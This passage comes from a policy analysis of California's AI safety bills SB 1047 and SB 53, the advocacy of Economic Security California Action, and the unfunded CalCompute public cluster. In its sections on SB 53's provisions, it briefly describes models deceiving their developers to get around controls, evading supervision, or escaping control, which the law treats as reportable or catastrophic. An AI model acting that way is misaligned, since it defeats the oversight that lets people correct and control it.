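They therefore prefer rules that shape the market in advance. Such rules could bar companies from operating in several layers at once, or require cloud companies to offer everyone the same published prices, which closely resembles the pricing duty in SB 1047. Other rules would make it easier to switch providers, or create public options and user-owned cooperatives. They consider equal-treatment rules harder to enforce than a ban on operating in several layers, because regulators have to monitor prices or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid of their supplier.

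The scholars expect a public cloud to increase competition only "marginally". Economic Security Project promised more in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), saying that CalCompute would "dilute this concentrated market". The scholars' estimate seems more realistic for a single state's cluster in a market worth over $100 billion a quarter.

ESCAA's parent organization, the Economic Security Project, knew this work. Foster cited Sitaraman in her commentary, and the organization thanked him for helping to plan an April 2024 workshop of 35 experts, which it described in *Building a New Political Economy for AI* (2024). The workshop took place two months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it could not have inspired CalCompute. But Sitaraman had already proposed a public option for AI in a newspaper article he co-wrote in 2019.

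### Does concentration make AI less safe?

The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman offer one answer to the question Olle left open. They warn that concentrated industries have single points of failure. A cyberattack or an employee's mistake at one cloud company could disable dozens of AI applications and the services that depend on them. If hospitals all relied on one flawed diagnostic model, its errors would affect patients everywhere, which they write could be catastrophic in a pandemic.

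This danger comes from many people depending on the same system. The safety groups were worried instead about a model capable enough to help build a weapon or attack infrastructure. More suppliers would reduce the first danger but might do little about the second, which was the main target of Wiener's bills.

Competition might even make the second danger worse. A company with a secure lead can delay a release for more testing, while one with close rivals may fear losing customers if it waits. ESCAA's statements do not address this possibility. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that more competition could produce less biased AI and better privacy, since customers would choose those products. That reasoning works for harms customers notice and care about, but less well for a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

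ESCAA's claim that companies put profit first also needs qualifying. Its main evidence is an analogy with social media, and AI developers do not all behave alike. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that Anthropic, which trains frontier models, supported SB 53. ESCAA itself said that the bill wrote into law commitments that leading companies had already made voluntarily, an approach it called "trust, but verify".

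That phrase suggests a more defensible version of the argument. Even if most developers are careful, any of them can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, and a careful company may lose business to a careless one. Binding rules reduce both problems. This version requires only that profit sometimes conflicts with safety, so it applies whether the industry has three companies or thirty, and the case for safety rules does not depend on the case against monopoly.

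### Lobbying and the record of regulation

Several organizations shared ESCAA's view of the veto. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed an industry pressure campaign, and Accountable Tech, a progressive advocacy group, called the veto a giveaway to large technology companies. A year later, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on chatbots for children. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill and so had a stake in the explanation, attributed that veto to a multimillion-dollar lobbying effort. These accounts show that companies lobbied but don't prove that lobbying changed Newsom's mind.

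More specific evidence comes from New York. Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that ran advertisements against Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator, had won passage of an AI law similar to SB 53. Such spending can discourage other legislators even if it fails to defeat its target.

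ESCAA and its parent organization, the Economic Security Project, also relied on polls. ESCAA said 80% of voters nationally supported SB 1047, and the Economic Security Project cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults favored safety and security over speed in AI development. These figures suggest a gap between public opinion and the law, but they don't show whether people would accept the drawbacks of a particular bill.

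The claim that lobbying keeps AI companies unregulated goes too far. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary condemning the veto of SB 1047, noted that the bill had passed the Legislature easily despite fierce industry opposition. Consumer Watchdog, which also criticized the veto, reported that Newsom publicized his signing of 17 other AI bills when he vetoed it. One required developers to disclose their training data. Yet when Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, Olle said that technology executives had faced "no guardrails to prevent widespread harm" until that day.

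The record better supports the narrower claim that industry pressure makes the strictest rules the hardest to pass. That is still a reason to act early. Narechania and Sitaraman point to a familiar dilemma in technology policy. Governments know little about a technology when it is new, and by the time they understand it, its makers may be powerful enough to block regulation.

### Why the public would need both remedies

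Safety rules limit what developers may do, but they do not require anyone to build AI for useful, unprofitable purposes. Foster argued that a public cluster could support that work because it would not face commercial pressure. She said it would complement private cloud companies, not replace them.

ESCAA called public-interest AI a "safeguard" against corporate abuse, but did not explain how a public cluster would prevent a catastrophe. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described CalCompute as supporting "AI research and safety testing", which suggests one possible way. Academics with enough computing power could check developers' safety claims or study dangerous behavior in models they ran themselves. The benefit would depend on companies giving them access to the models and on the cluster's managers setting aside time for the work. Even then,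 the cluster could not stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model.

ESCAA's argument therefore gives an organization good reasons to support both policies. It does not show that they belonged in the same bill.

### Compliance costs

The Chamber of Progress warned that SB 1047 would strengthen the largest AI companies. Sitaraman noted that Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument about AI regulation in general at a 2025 summit in Paris.

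Wiener answered by pointing to the bill's size thresholds. The final text of SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a startup that spent $5 million training a model would have had no duties under the bill. The same was true of a startup that spent $5 million fine-tuning someone else's model, because the threshold for fine-tuning was $10 million.

For a developer spending $500 million on a model above the computing threshold, an assumed compliance cost of $5 million would have added 1% to the cost of training. The rules would have burdened the large developer and spared the small one, contrary to what the critics predicted.

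For a newcomer spending just over $100 million, the same $5 million would have added 5%. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the attorney general would have had to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, and companies with experienced legal teams would probably have handled that uncertainty better. Still, a newcomer would have had to find $100 million for training before paying anything for compliance, so the cost of computing was the larger barrier, as ESCAA argued.

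The thresholds also would not have helped startups if large developers had stopped releasing models for fear of being held liable for retrained copies. A critic raises this concern in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

ESCAA replied that sensible rules encourage innovation. Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies economic development, supported SB 1047 with a related argument in *California’s Proposed Regulation Would Strengthen, Not Harm, AI*. She wrote that public support had been crucial to technology from the early semiconductor industry to the internet. That history is good evidence for CalCompute but weaker evidence for audits. Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that regulation can increase innovation, but they mean rules that open markets to competitors. ESCAA applied the claim to safety rules without showing that it holds for them.

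### Wider access and dangerous capabilities

CalCompute and the safety rules in SB 1047 could work against each other. The bill would have required cloud companies to check on large buyers of computing power, while CalCompute was supposed to give more people access to it. Some of those people might misuse it or build a dangerous model by accident.

The scale of a public cluster limits this risk. A cluster one hundredth the size of the smallest one SB 1047 covered would have to run a single project without interruption for more than three years to reach the bill's training threshold. Its managers could easily notice and refuse such a project.

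Smaller projects can be dangerous too. Someone could use a modest amount of computing power to retrain an open model to ignore its safeguards. But that person could already rent that much computing power commercially, so a public cluster that screened its users would add little danger.

The objection would become stronger if CalCompute succeeded. A cluster large enough to compete with the biggest companies could also train frontier models, which would give California more developers to supervise. ESCAA needs a public service large enough to affect the market but small enough, or closely enough supervised, to be safe. In its statements, ESCAA does not specify what size or level of supervision would meet both conditions.

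### Public money for the same suppliers

A public cluster needs chips and may need cloud services, so the state could end up paying the companies whose power it wants to reduce. Narechania and Sitaraman raised this concern about the National AI Research Resource, a federal plan to give researchers access to computing power. The plan allowed commercial cloud services as one option. They warned that if the government simply bought time from the largest providers, it would entrench those companies further.

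California could avoid much of this by owning its cluster, as Wiener proposed in the first version of SB 1047, but ownership would not solve the problem with chips. Narechania and Sitaraman report a price of $40,000 for Nvidia's H100, so 1,000 of them would cost $40 million, and Nvidia would receive that money whether the buyer was a university or Amazon. The state could buy from a competitor such as AMD or attach conditions to its purchases, but one cluster would give it little bargaining power.

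ESCAA's allies seem less worried about entrenchment than the scholars are. Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026) praises the federal plan as a way to use partnerships with private companies and does not mention the risk of entrenchment. Such a partnership could still help researchers who cannot afford computing power, but it would subsidize customers and do little to make the market more competitive.

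### Catastrophe and present harms

Some critics of corporate power think that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms already happening. Carvalho (2025) wrote in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots had overshadowed the political and economic risks. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* criticized both "speculative doomsday predictions" and utopian promises for treating the public as spectators. These critics share many of ESCAA's views about large technology companies, so their objection is harder for ESCAA to dismiss than the industry's.

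The Economic Security Project's paper on the April 2024 workshop called for action on "immediate, ongoing harms" and discussed surveillance, working conditions and carbon emissions. It listed CalCompute among its proposals but did not mention catastrophic risk, although ESCAA was then campaigning for SB 1047.

Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) could reply that it worked on both, since in April 2025 it presented SB 53 and the bill against algorithmic price fixing as parts of one campaign against corporate power. SB 1047 also did not prevent Newsom from signing other AI bills in 2024. Accountable Tech's statement on the veto mentioned threats to civil rights and the environment alongside "other catastrophic harms", so at least one other progressive group saw no need to choose between these concerns.

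Economic Security California Action still has limited time and money. Its website lists one legislative advocate for California, and hours spent on safety audits could not go to rents or wages. Whether the work on audits was worthwhile depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, which the group never tried to estimate, and partly on what else it could have achieved.

### The separate link to income inequality

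In its statements, ESCAA develops the link between AI safety and corporate power but says much less about income inequality. Olle said in 2024 that future innovations should be "equitable and accessible to all", and ESCAA said in 2025 that SB 53 would help people share the benefits of AI "more equitably". Neither statement explains how the legislation would raise anyone's income. The first users of a public computing cluster would be researchers, startup founders and public institutions, and few would come from the low-income families ESCAA usually campaigns for. Those families might benefit later from cheaper services or new jobs, but only if the projects succeeded and the savings reached them.

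Narechania and Sitaraman argue that when a few companies dominate an industry, most of its profits go to their shareholders, executives and best-paid engineers. Inequality between countries can also grow, because the leading companies are in a few rich countries but collect data from everywhere.

The Economic Security Project wrote about inequality in most detail in its April 2026 brief, after Newsom had signed SB 53. It warned that AI could reduce the share of national income that goes to workers. Its proposals included cash payments to people who lose their jobs, better unemployment insurance and taxes on the gains from AI. On prices, it cited a finding that landlords who used RealPage's algorithm charged renters an average of $70 a month more. It mentioned CalCompute in a separate part of the brief about competition. The brief did not discuss catastrophic risk, so it does not connect inequality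 to the main purpose of the safety rules.

Olle made part of this connection herself that month when she told Politico that dominant companies had a "stranglehold" on the market that stifled startups, and that California's economic engine could be "better spread out". She was arguing for more competition, which would probably make wealth less concentrated.

Brookings' *AI's Economic Peril to Democracy* argues that high inequality gives elites more political influence and weakens democratic institutions, which then become less able to reduce inequality. Weakened institutions could also be less able to pass and enforce safety rules. ESCAA has not made this argument, but it would connect the group's work on incomes to the safety groups' concerns more closely than anything in its statements on the two bills.

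Some safety organizations have also begun to address inequality and corporate power. Future of Life Institute's *AI's Role in Reshaping Power Distribution* lists "unprecedented inequality" and concentrated control among the risks of advanced AI and calls for competitive markets. The New Republic quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, as predicting that inequality would probably get worse. The same article quoted Michael Tubbs, ESCAA's partner in the Stockton cash program, as saying that the people AI harms should have an ownership stake.

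## SB 53: how the alliance passed a narrower law

After the veto of SB 1047, Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) and Encode returned to the Legislature with a smaller bill and a new partner, the Secure AI Project. SB 53 began in early 2025 as a whistleblower bill that also included CalCompute. Wiener added most of its safety rules in July and cut some of them back in September. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

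### The early bill

The version of SB 53 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard in April 2025 had two parts. One protected employees who warned of dangerous AI models. The other revived the plan for CalCompute, which had been one of many provisions in SB 1047.

The whistleblower rules applied to companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. These companies could not punish an employee for reporting a "critical risk" to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. The bill defined a critical risk as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Employees could also report that the company had misled people about how it managed such risks. An employee who sued had to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then had to prove,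 by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

In a joint letter, the co-sponsors and their allies argued that AI workers needed special protection. In older industries, a safety hazard usually breaks an existing rule, and the law already protects people who report violations. AI had so few rules that a dangerous practice could be legal, leaving anyone who reported it unprotected. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal channels for such reports. ESCAA signed the letter, but the passages that committee staff quoted deal only with whistleblowers.

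The committee received no letters of opposition. Thirteen organizations besides the sponsors supported the bill, most of them AI research and safety groups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. The vote is weak evidence of support for the law Newsom signed, because the Assembly later added the safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting.

### The governor's working group

Newsom had responded to the defeat of SB 1047 by convening the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers manage their own risks but have to show outsiders how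 they do it.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the report's advice in their July analysis. The working group recommended that developers disclose the risks they find and what they do about them, and drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. It also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents, letting users report them voluntarily, and protecting whistleblowers who report dangers even when no law has been broken. It wanted independent evaluators to assess models because developers cannot fully understand the risks of a new technology by themselves and outside evaluators have no commercial ties to developers.

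The report was more cautious about which developers to regulate. It advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older tools such as search engines. According to the report, computing power worked best as a first filter that was easy to apply. The report also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, since a small company can build a powerful model, and cited DeepSeek as an example.

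The report gave Wiener a strong argument for new safety rules because Newsom himself had asked for the advice. It gave less support to CalCompute, ESCAA's half of the bill. The Secure AI Project's coalition letter tied the safety provisions to the report but justified CalCompute by comparing it with a public cluster under way in New York.

### The July expansion

Wiener announced his amendments on 9 July, shortly after Congress dropped the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The amended bill required large developers to publish a safety and security protocol, issue a transparency report with each new model, and report serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could change that definition.

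A week later, the Assembly privacy committee made the bill stricter in several ways, with Wiener's agreement:

- Developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and what they would do when a model reached one.
- An incident that put lives in immediate danger would have to reach the authorities within 24 hours.
- Outside auditors would check each year, from 2030, whether developers followed their own protocols.
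- The definition of catastrophic risk would start at 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100.

Committee staff defended the audits by comparing self-assessment to students grading their own exams, which a teacher would not allow. They set the date at 2030 because there were few qualified AI auditors, and a legal requirement four years away would help the profession grow.

The committee also made one change in the industry's favor, by counting only developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue as large. Staff noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own transparency proposal.

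The July text left the penalties blank, and the committee filled them in. A company that broke the rules unknowingly and put no one in danger would pay up to $10,000, and only if it failed to correct a first violation within 30 days. The maximum was $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, and $1 million for one that was both. A company that repeated a knowing and dangerous violation could pay up to $10 million. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0, after a 12 to 0 vote in the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

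### The September cuts

On 5 September, a week before the Assembly vote, Wiener narrowed the bill again. Assembly privacy committee staff wrote that the amendments addressed "opposition concerns". Their account fits the main opposition letter, a detailed list of objections that the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had sent the committee in July.

| What the trade groups asked for in July | What the September text did |
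|---|---|
| Stop the Attorney General from redefining who is covered | The Department of Technology makes recommendations and the Legislature decides |
| Keep contractors out of the definition of employee | Removed contractors from the whistleblower rules |
| Let existing model cards serve as transparency reports | Agreed |
| Leave out public information, federal activity and harms to which the model did not materially contribute | Excluded all three from catastrophic risk |
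| Punish only intentional false statements | Exempted reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Base the rules on a model's risk, not the developer's size | Kept the size test and raised it to $500 million in revenue |
| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | Gave no grace period, and dropped the 30 days offered in July |

The bill no longer required audits either. The working group had argued strongly for outside evaluation, so this change moved the bill away from the report it was supposed to carry out. The trade groups also used the report selectively, quoting its warning about size thresholds but not its case for independent evaluators.

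Staff described the change in penalties as a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Under the July tiers, the $10 million maximum applied only to repeated violations that were both knowing and dangerous, and a first such violation was already capped at $1 million. The September amendments therefore lowered the maximum only for repeat offenders. They also abolished the lowest tier, which is why the trade groups then complained that a paperwork error could cost $1 million. Under the text, the amount depends on the severity of the violation, which partly addresses that complaint.

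The April bill's whistleblower protection covered all of a developer's employees, but the September text covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes engineers on other teams who come across a danger and outside testers hired to probe a model for weaknesses. They would have to rely on older laws that protect workers who report violations. The co-sponsors had described this gap in the spring.

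Other amendments reduced what the public and the state would learn. The July text would have required developers to publish their assessments of risks from models they used only inside the company. Now they send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, which keeps them confidential. The July text also required a report whenever someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The September text requires one only if the theft results in death or injury, so this rule might not cover a foreign government's theft of a frontier model.

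Wiener also agreed to bar local governments from regulating frontier models, so cities could no longer add rules stricter than the state's.

The CalCompute plan changed little between the version the Senate saw in April and the September text, and none of the opposition letters quoted in the two Assembly analyses criticizes it. Nearly all the concessions in 2025 came from the safety rules, whereas in the 2024 negotiations ESCAA had lost the pricing duty and CalCompute had been redesigned.

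### Who the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable AI model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a large company counts as large.

When smaller frontier developers release a new model, they must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. Committee staff and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses both describe the main penalty clause as applying only to large frontier developers.

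The revenue test largely answers the 2024 objection that safety rules would burden well-funded newcomers. Under SB 53, such a company could raise $2 billion from investors and still avoid most of the duties, because investment is not revenue. This fits ESCAA's view that the rules should apply to the dominant companies. It also leaves a company with few customers and a very dangerous model facing only the basic requirements, a problem the working group foresaw.

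### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it is both material and foreseeable, and if a frontier model could help to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
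- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The law does not count a fall in share prices, however large, as property damage. It also does not cover harm from information that a model outputs if that information is available from a public source in much the same form.

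The July version included models that "assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted version covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal shut down a power grid by directing a model step by step, the attack would fall outside the definition as worded, unless the model also escaped control. Nathan Calvin had cited help for human hackers as one of the dangers when he argued for SB 1047.

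### What large developers must do

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover models used inside the company, including the risk that a model evades the people supervising it. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

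The law sets no minimum standard for these practices. It requires the developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. The developer can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could respond by promising very little, and it would then be up to customers, journalists and legislators to read the framework and object.

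Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth, the only one that can warn the state before anyone is hurt, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Behavior provoked by a test designed to elicit it does not count. Senator Scott Wiener called the requirement to report such deception a world first in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from the week after the Legislature passed the bill.

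According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Department of Justice estimated that enforcement would cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The department said it could not absorb the cost. The actual cost may be lower, because the estimate included reviewing incident reports, a task that the September amendments gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

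### The two bills compared

The table sets the final text of SB 1047 beside SB 53 as enacted.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Test models, add safeguards, build a shutdown capability | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish reports on new models |
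| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Not prohibited |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Liability | Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders | No new liability for harm caused by AI |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
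| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough compute to train a covered model | No duties |
| CalCompute | Plan due by January 2026, if funded | Plan due by January 2027, if funded |

The gap between the two bills' penalties grows with the cost of training the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But the Attorney General could have sought the larger sum only after a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 lets the state act before any harm occurs, such as when a company fails to publish a report. Its maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year,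 so bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine.

New York legislators were willing to go further than SB 53 with a similar bill, the RAISE Act. The version they passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave developers 72 hours to report incidents. But unlike SB 53, it did not require a separate transparency report for each model.

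In SB 53, the co-sponsors kept the provisions for finding out about dangers but gave up most of those for preventing them. The largest loss for the safety groups was the power to stop a release. SB 1047 would have let the state go to court over a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas under SB 53 a developer can describe a serious risk in its report and release the model on the same day.

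### Supporters and opponents

By September, the bill had more than 40 supporters besides its sponsors, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. They included the California Democratic Party and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization. More labor organizations backed it than had initially backed SB 1047. ESCAA's role in recruiting them is unclear, and they had their own reasons to support the bill, which protected whistleblowers and gave labor a place in planning CalCompute.

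The University of California supported SB 53 too, although some of its researchers had opposed SB 1047. The university still stood to gain a computing cluster, and SB 53's safety rules required much less of developers than SB 1047's.

Anthropic was the most unusual supporter, since the law would regulate it directly. In a letter quoted by the Assembly privacy committee, the company said it would prefer federal rules but could not wait for agreement in Washington. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and said it already did most of what the bill required. It argued that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with competitors.

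Anthropic's support is good evidence that a frontier developer could operate under the law, but weaker evidence that the law would make anyone safer, because a company has good reason to welcome rules that require little of it and bind its rivals. Still, the case for turning voluntary commitments into law doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Anthropic did not include CalCompute in its list of the bill's benefits.

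Nine business groups still objected to the bill. Five, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. No frontier developer is listed as an opponent under its own name, though trade associations often speak for members that prefer to stay out of a dispute.

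In a July letter, the Chamber of Progress had argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was too vague and relied on speculation. It also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which Wiener had by then replaced with one based on the number of operations. Trade groups led by the Chamber of Commerce made a more careful case, comparing the required cybersecurity details to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. The September text lets developers give more general descriptions and withhold details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets.

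Their most serious remaining objection was that SB 53 does not state clearly where the original developer's responsibility ends when an unrelated company modifies a model and makes it more dangerous. SB 1047 had the same problem. It matters less in a disclosure law, but it could still leave doubt about who must report an incident.

### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, according to official records. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses dated the vote 12 September but noted that the roll call was not yet available, so the count may not be final. Economic Security California Action announced the result on 13 September as news from that day. SB 1047 had drawn 16 votes against in the Assembly a year earlier, more than twice as many.

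The Senate's vote to accept the Assembly's amendments was its only one on the safety framework, the incident reports and the $1 million penalty.

Several things had changed since 2024, and their effects are hard to separate. The bill required less of developers and drew on advice that Newsom had commissioned. An AI company supported it, and the failed attempt in Congress to block state laws had drawn attention to the lack of federal rules. Olle mentioned both the governor's experts and the defeat in Congress when she argued in July that California should act.

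### How the sponsors described the bill

The co-sponsors and Wiener presented the same bill in different ways. Encode AI opened its July release with transparency and accountability for the largest AI companies. Only Olle mentioned CalCompute, the public computing cluster, in a quotation that began with the safety rules. The release was about safety amendments, which partly explains the emphasis.

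Economic Security California Action reversed the order after the Assembly vote. Its headline put safety first, but the opening sentence began with wider access to computing power, and the next paragraph described how CalCompute would loosen the hold of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The group turned to the safety rules only after that, introducing them with "also". Olle's statement followed the same pattern. She called the bill a breakthrough for people who believe technology should serve the public, and mentioned the governor's working group only after discussing CalCompute.

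Senator Scott Wiener led with disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers, and then described CalCompute as "an industrial policy for AI". He did not include CalCompute in his list of what the bill took from the working group's report. He quoted eight supporters, and seven spoke about safety, transparency or trust. Only the head of the Omidyar Network mentioned wider access, saying that the bill "democratizes AI".

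Their descriptions of the bill suited different audiences. Encode spoke to people worried about dangerous models, ESCAA to people worried about large companies, and Wiener to a governor who had received the expert advice he asked for. Each could do so truthfully because the bill covered both AI safety and public computing. But ESCAA and Wiener both wrote as though the law would create a working cluster, when it only orders a plan for one, and only if the Legislature provides the money.

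By the time Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action was less firm about putting access to computing power before safety. The group's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) again named computing access first, but it described the whole effort, including CalCompute, as a "multi-year campaign of advocacy for AI safety", wording that the group's partners could have used.

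## CalCompute since 2025: a public computing plan without state funding

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, gave California a legal plan for CalCompute but no money to carry it out. The 2026 budget left the plan out, and by the start of December 2026 the state had not appointed anyone to design the cluster. A volunteer group is writing its own version of the plan, and GovOps has proposed a new way to pay for CalCompute.

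### What the statute set up

As enacted, SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium within GovOps to write "a framework for the creation of a public cloud computing cluster". The framework must promote research that benefits the public and widen access to computing power.

The statute repeats several features of SB 1047's plan: a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, staff to run it and train its users, and a preference for housing it at the University of California. The ownership wording seems to rule out simply renting time from Amazon or Google, though it doesn't specify who must own the platform.

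Three authorities would choose the members.

| Seats | Whom the members represent | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labor organizations whose members are affected | Speaker of the Assembly |
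| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

The secretary, a member of the governor's cabinet, would therefore choose eight of the 14 members. Labor and public-interest groups would together have six seats, enough to influence the report but not to control it.

The consortium's report was due on 1 January 2027 and had to contain:

- a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing already in California;
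- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money;
- a plan for governing and operating it;
- rules for its use, including how to choose users and projects;
- an analysis of the state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it;
- details of any proposed contracts or partnerships with outside organizations;
- ways to give priority to the current public-sector workforce.

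Members would be unpaid, but the state would cover their expenses. The consortium would dissolve once it submitted the report, so legislators would still have to decide whether to build anything.

An early version of the bill already made CalCompute conditional on an appropriation (California Legislature, 2025). Until legislators provide one, the consortium does not exist and GovOps does not have to submit a report by the January deadline.

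Legislators would reasonably want to know CalCompute's cost before funding it, but under this condition the body responsible for estimating that cost cannot start work until they provide some money. However, its members are unpaid and the statute sets no minimum amount, so a small grant for a few staff and some travel would apparently be enough to bring the section into force.

### The 2026 budget

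In 2026, Newsom's administration requested money to carry out SB 53's safety rules, but not CalCompute. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) lists a request for one permanent manager at the Department of Technology and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants. Their work would include reviewing the law's definition of a frontier model each year. Committee staff recommended approval.

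The agenda for a hearing on 23 April covers 17 items from GovOps and several other state bodies. GovOps requested about $3.6 million for a new civil rights office and $4 million a year for a college teaching grant program. None of the items is for CalCompute. One agenda does not cover the whole budget, but a request for the consortium would naturally have come up at a hearing on GovOps.

The governor revises his January budget proposal each May. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace*, reported that CalCompute was left out of the budget during the May revision. It is unclear whether the administration had ever planned to include it.

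One explanation is that the state's finances made it difficult to propose a new computing cluster with no agreed price. According to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget*, Newsom's January proposal forecast a deficit of $2.9 billion for 2026–27 and $22 billion for the following year. In March, the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises legislators on the budget, recommended rejecting even the $4 million for teaching grants, partly to reduce future deficits. Higher tax revenue later improved the outlook.

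A shortage of money is a weaker explanation for not funding the planning stage. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026) puts General Fund spending at $253 billion. If the consortium had needed $360,000, the amount the Department of Technology requested for temporary help, that would have been about $1 of every $700,000 spent.

CalCompute also had strong competition for legislators' attention. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) emphasized stabilizing Medi-Cal, the state's health program for low-income people, and defending food assistance. These programs serve many of the families ESCAA usually campaigns for, so the group would have had good reason to put them ahead of a computing plan.

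### The volunteer consortium

In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group of University of California students, alumni and faculty, was still inviting applications for all 14 seats on the CalCompute consortium. The coalition's *What the Consortium Does* explained that the state could not appoint anyone without an appropriation. The coalition planned to vet candidates, nominate them to the appointing authorities and lobby for the money.

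After the budget left CalCompute out, an independent group already working with GovOps formed a consortium without waiting for the state. It uses the coalition's website. Its director, Daniel Romo, told Fox-Sowell that the group had the necessary connections and that "GovOps gave us their blessing".

That approval has no legal effect, because an agency cannot bring into effect a section of law that the Legislature has made conditional on funding. The volunteers' report will therefore be a private document. Legislators may find it useful, but SB 53 does not require GovOps to submit it to them.

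The group's fundraising page blurs this difference. The volunteers call their nonprofit CalCompute and say that it has "the mandate" to change the field and that its report is due to the Legislature. They also state on the page that the nonprofit is not a government agency.

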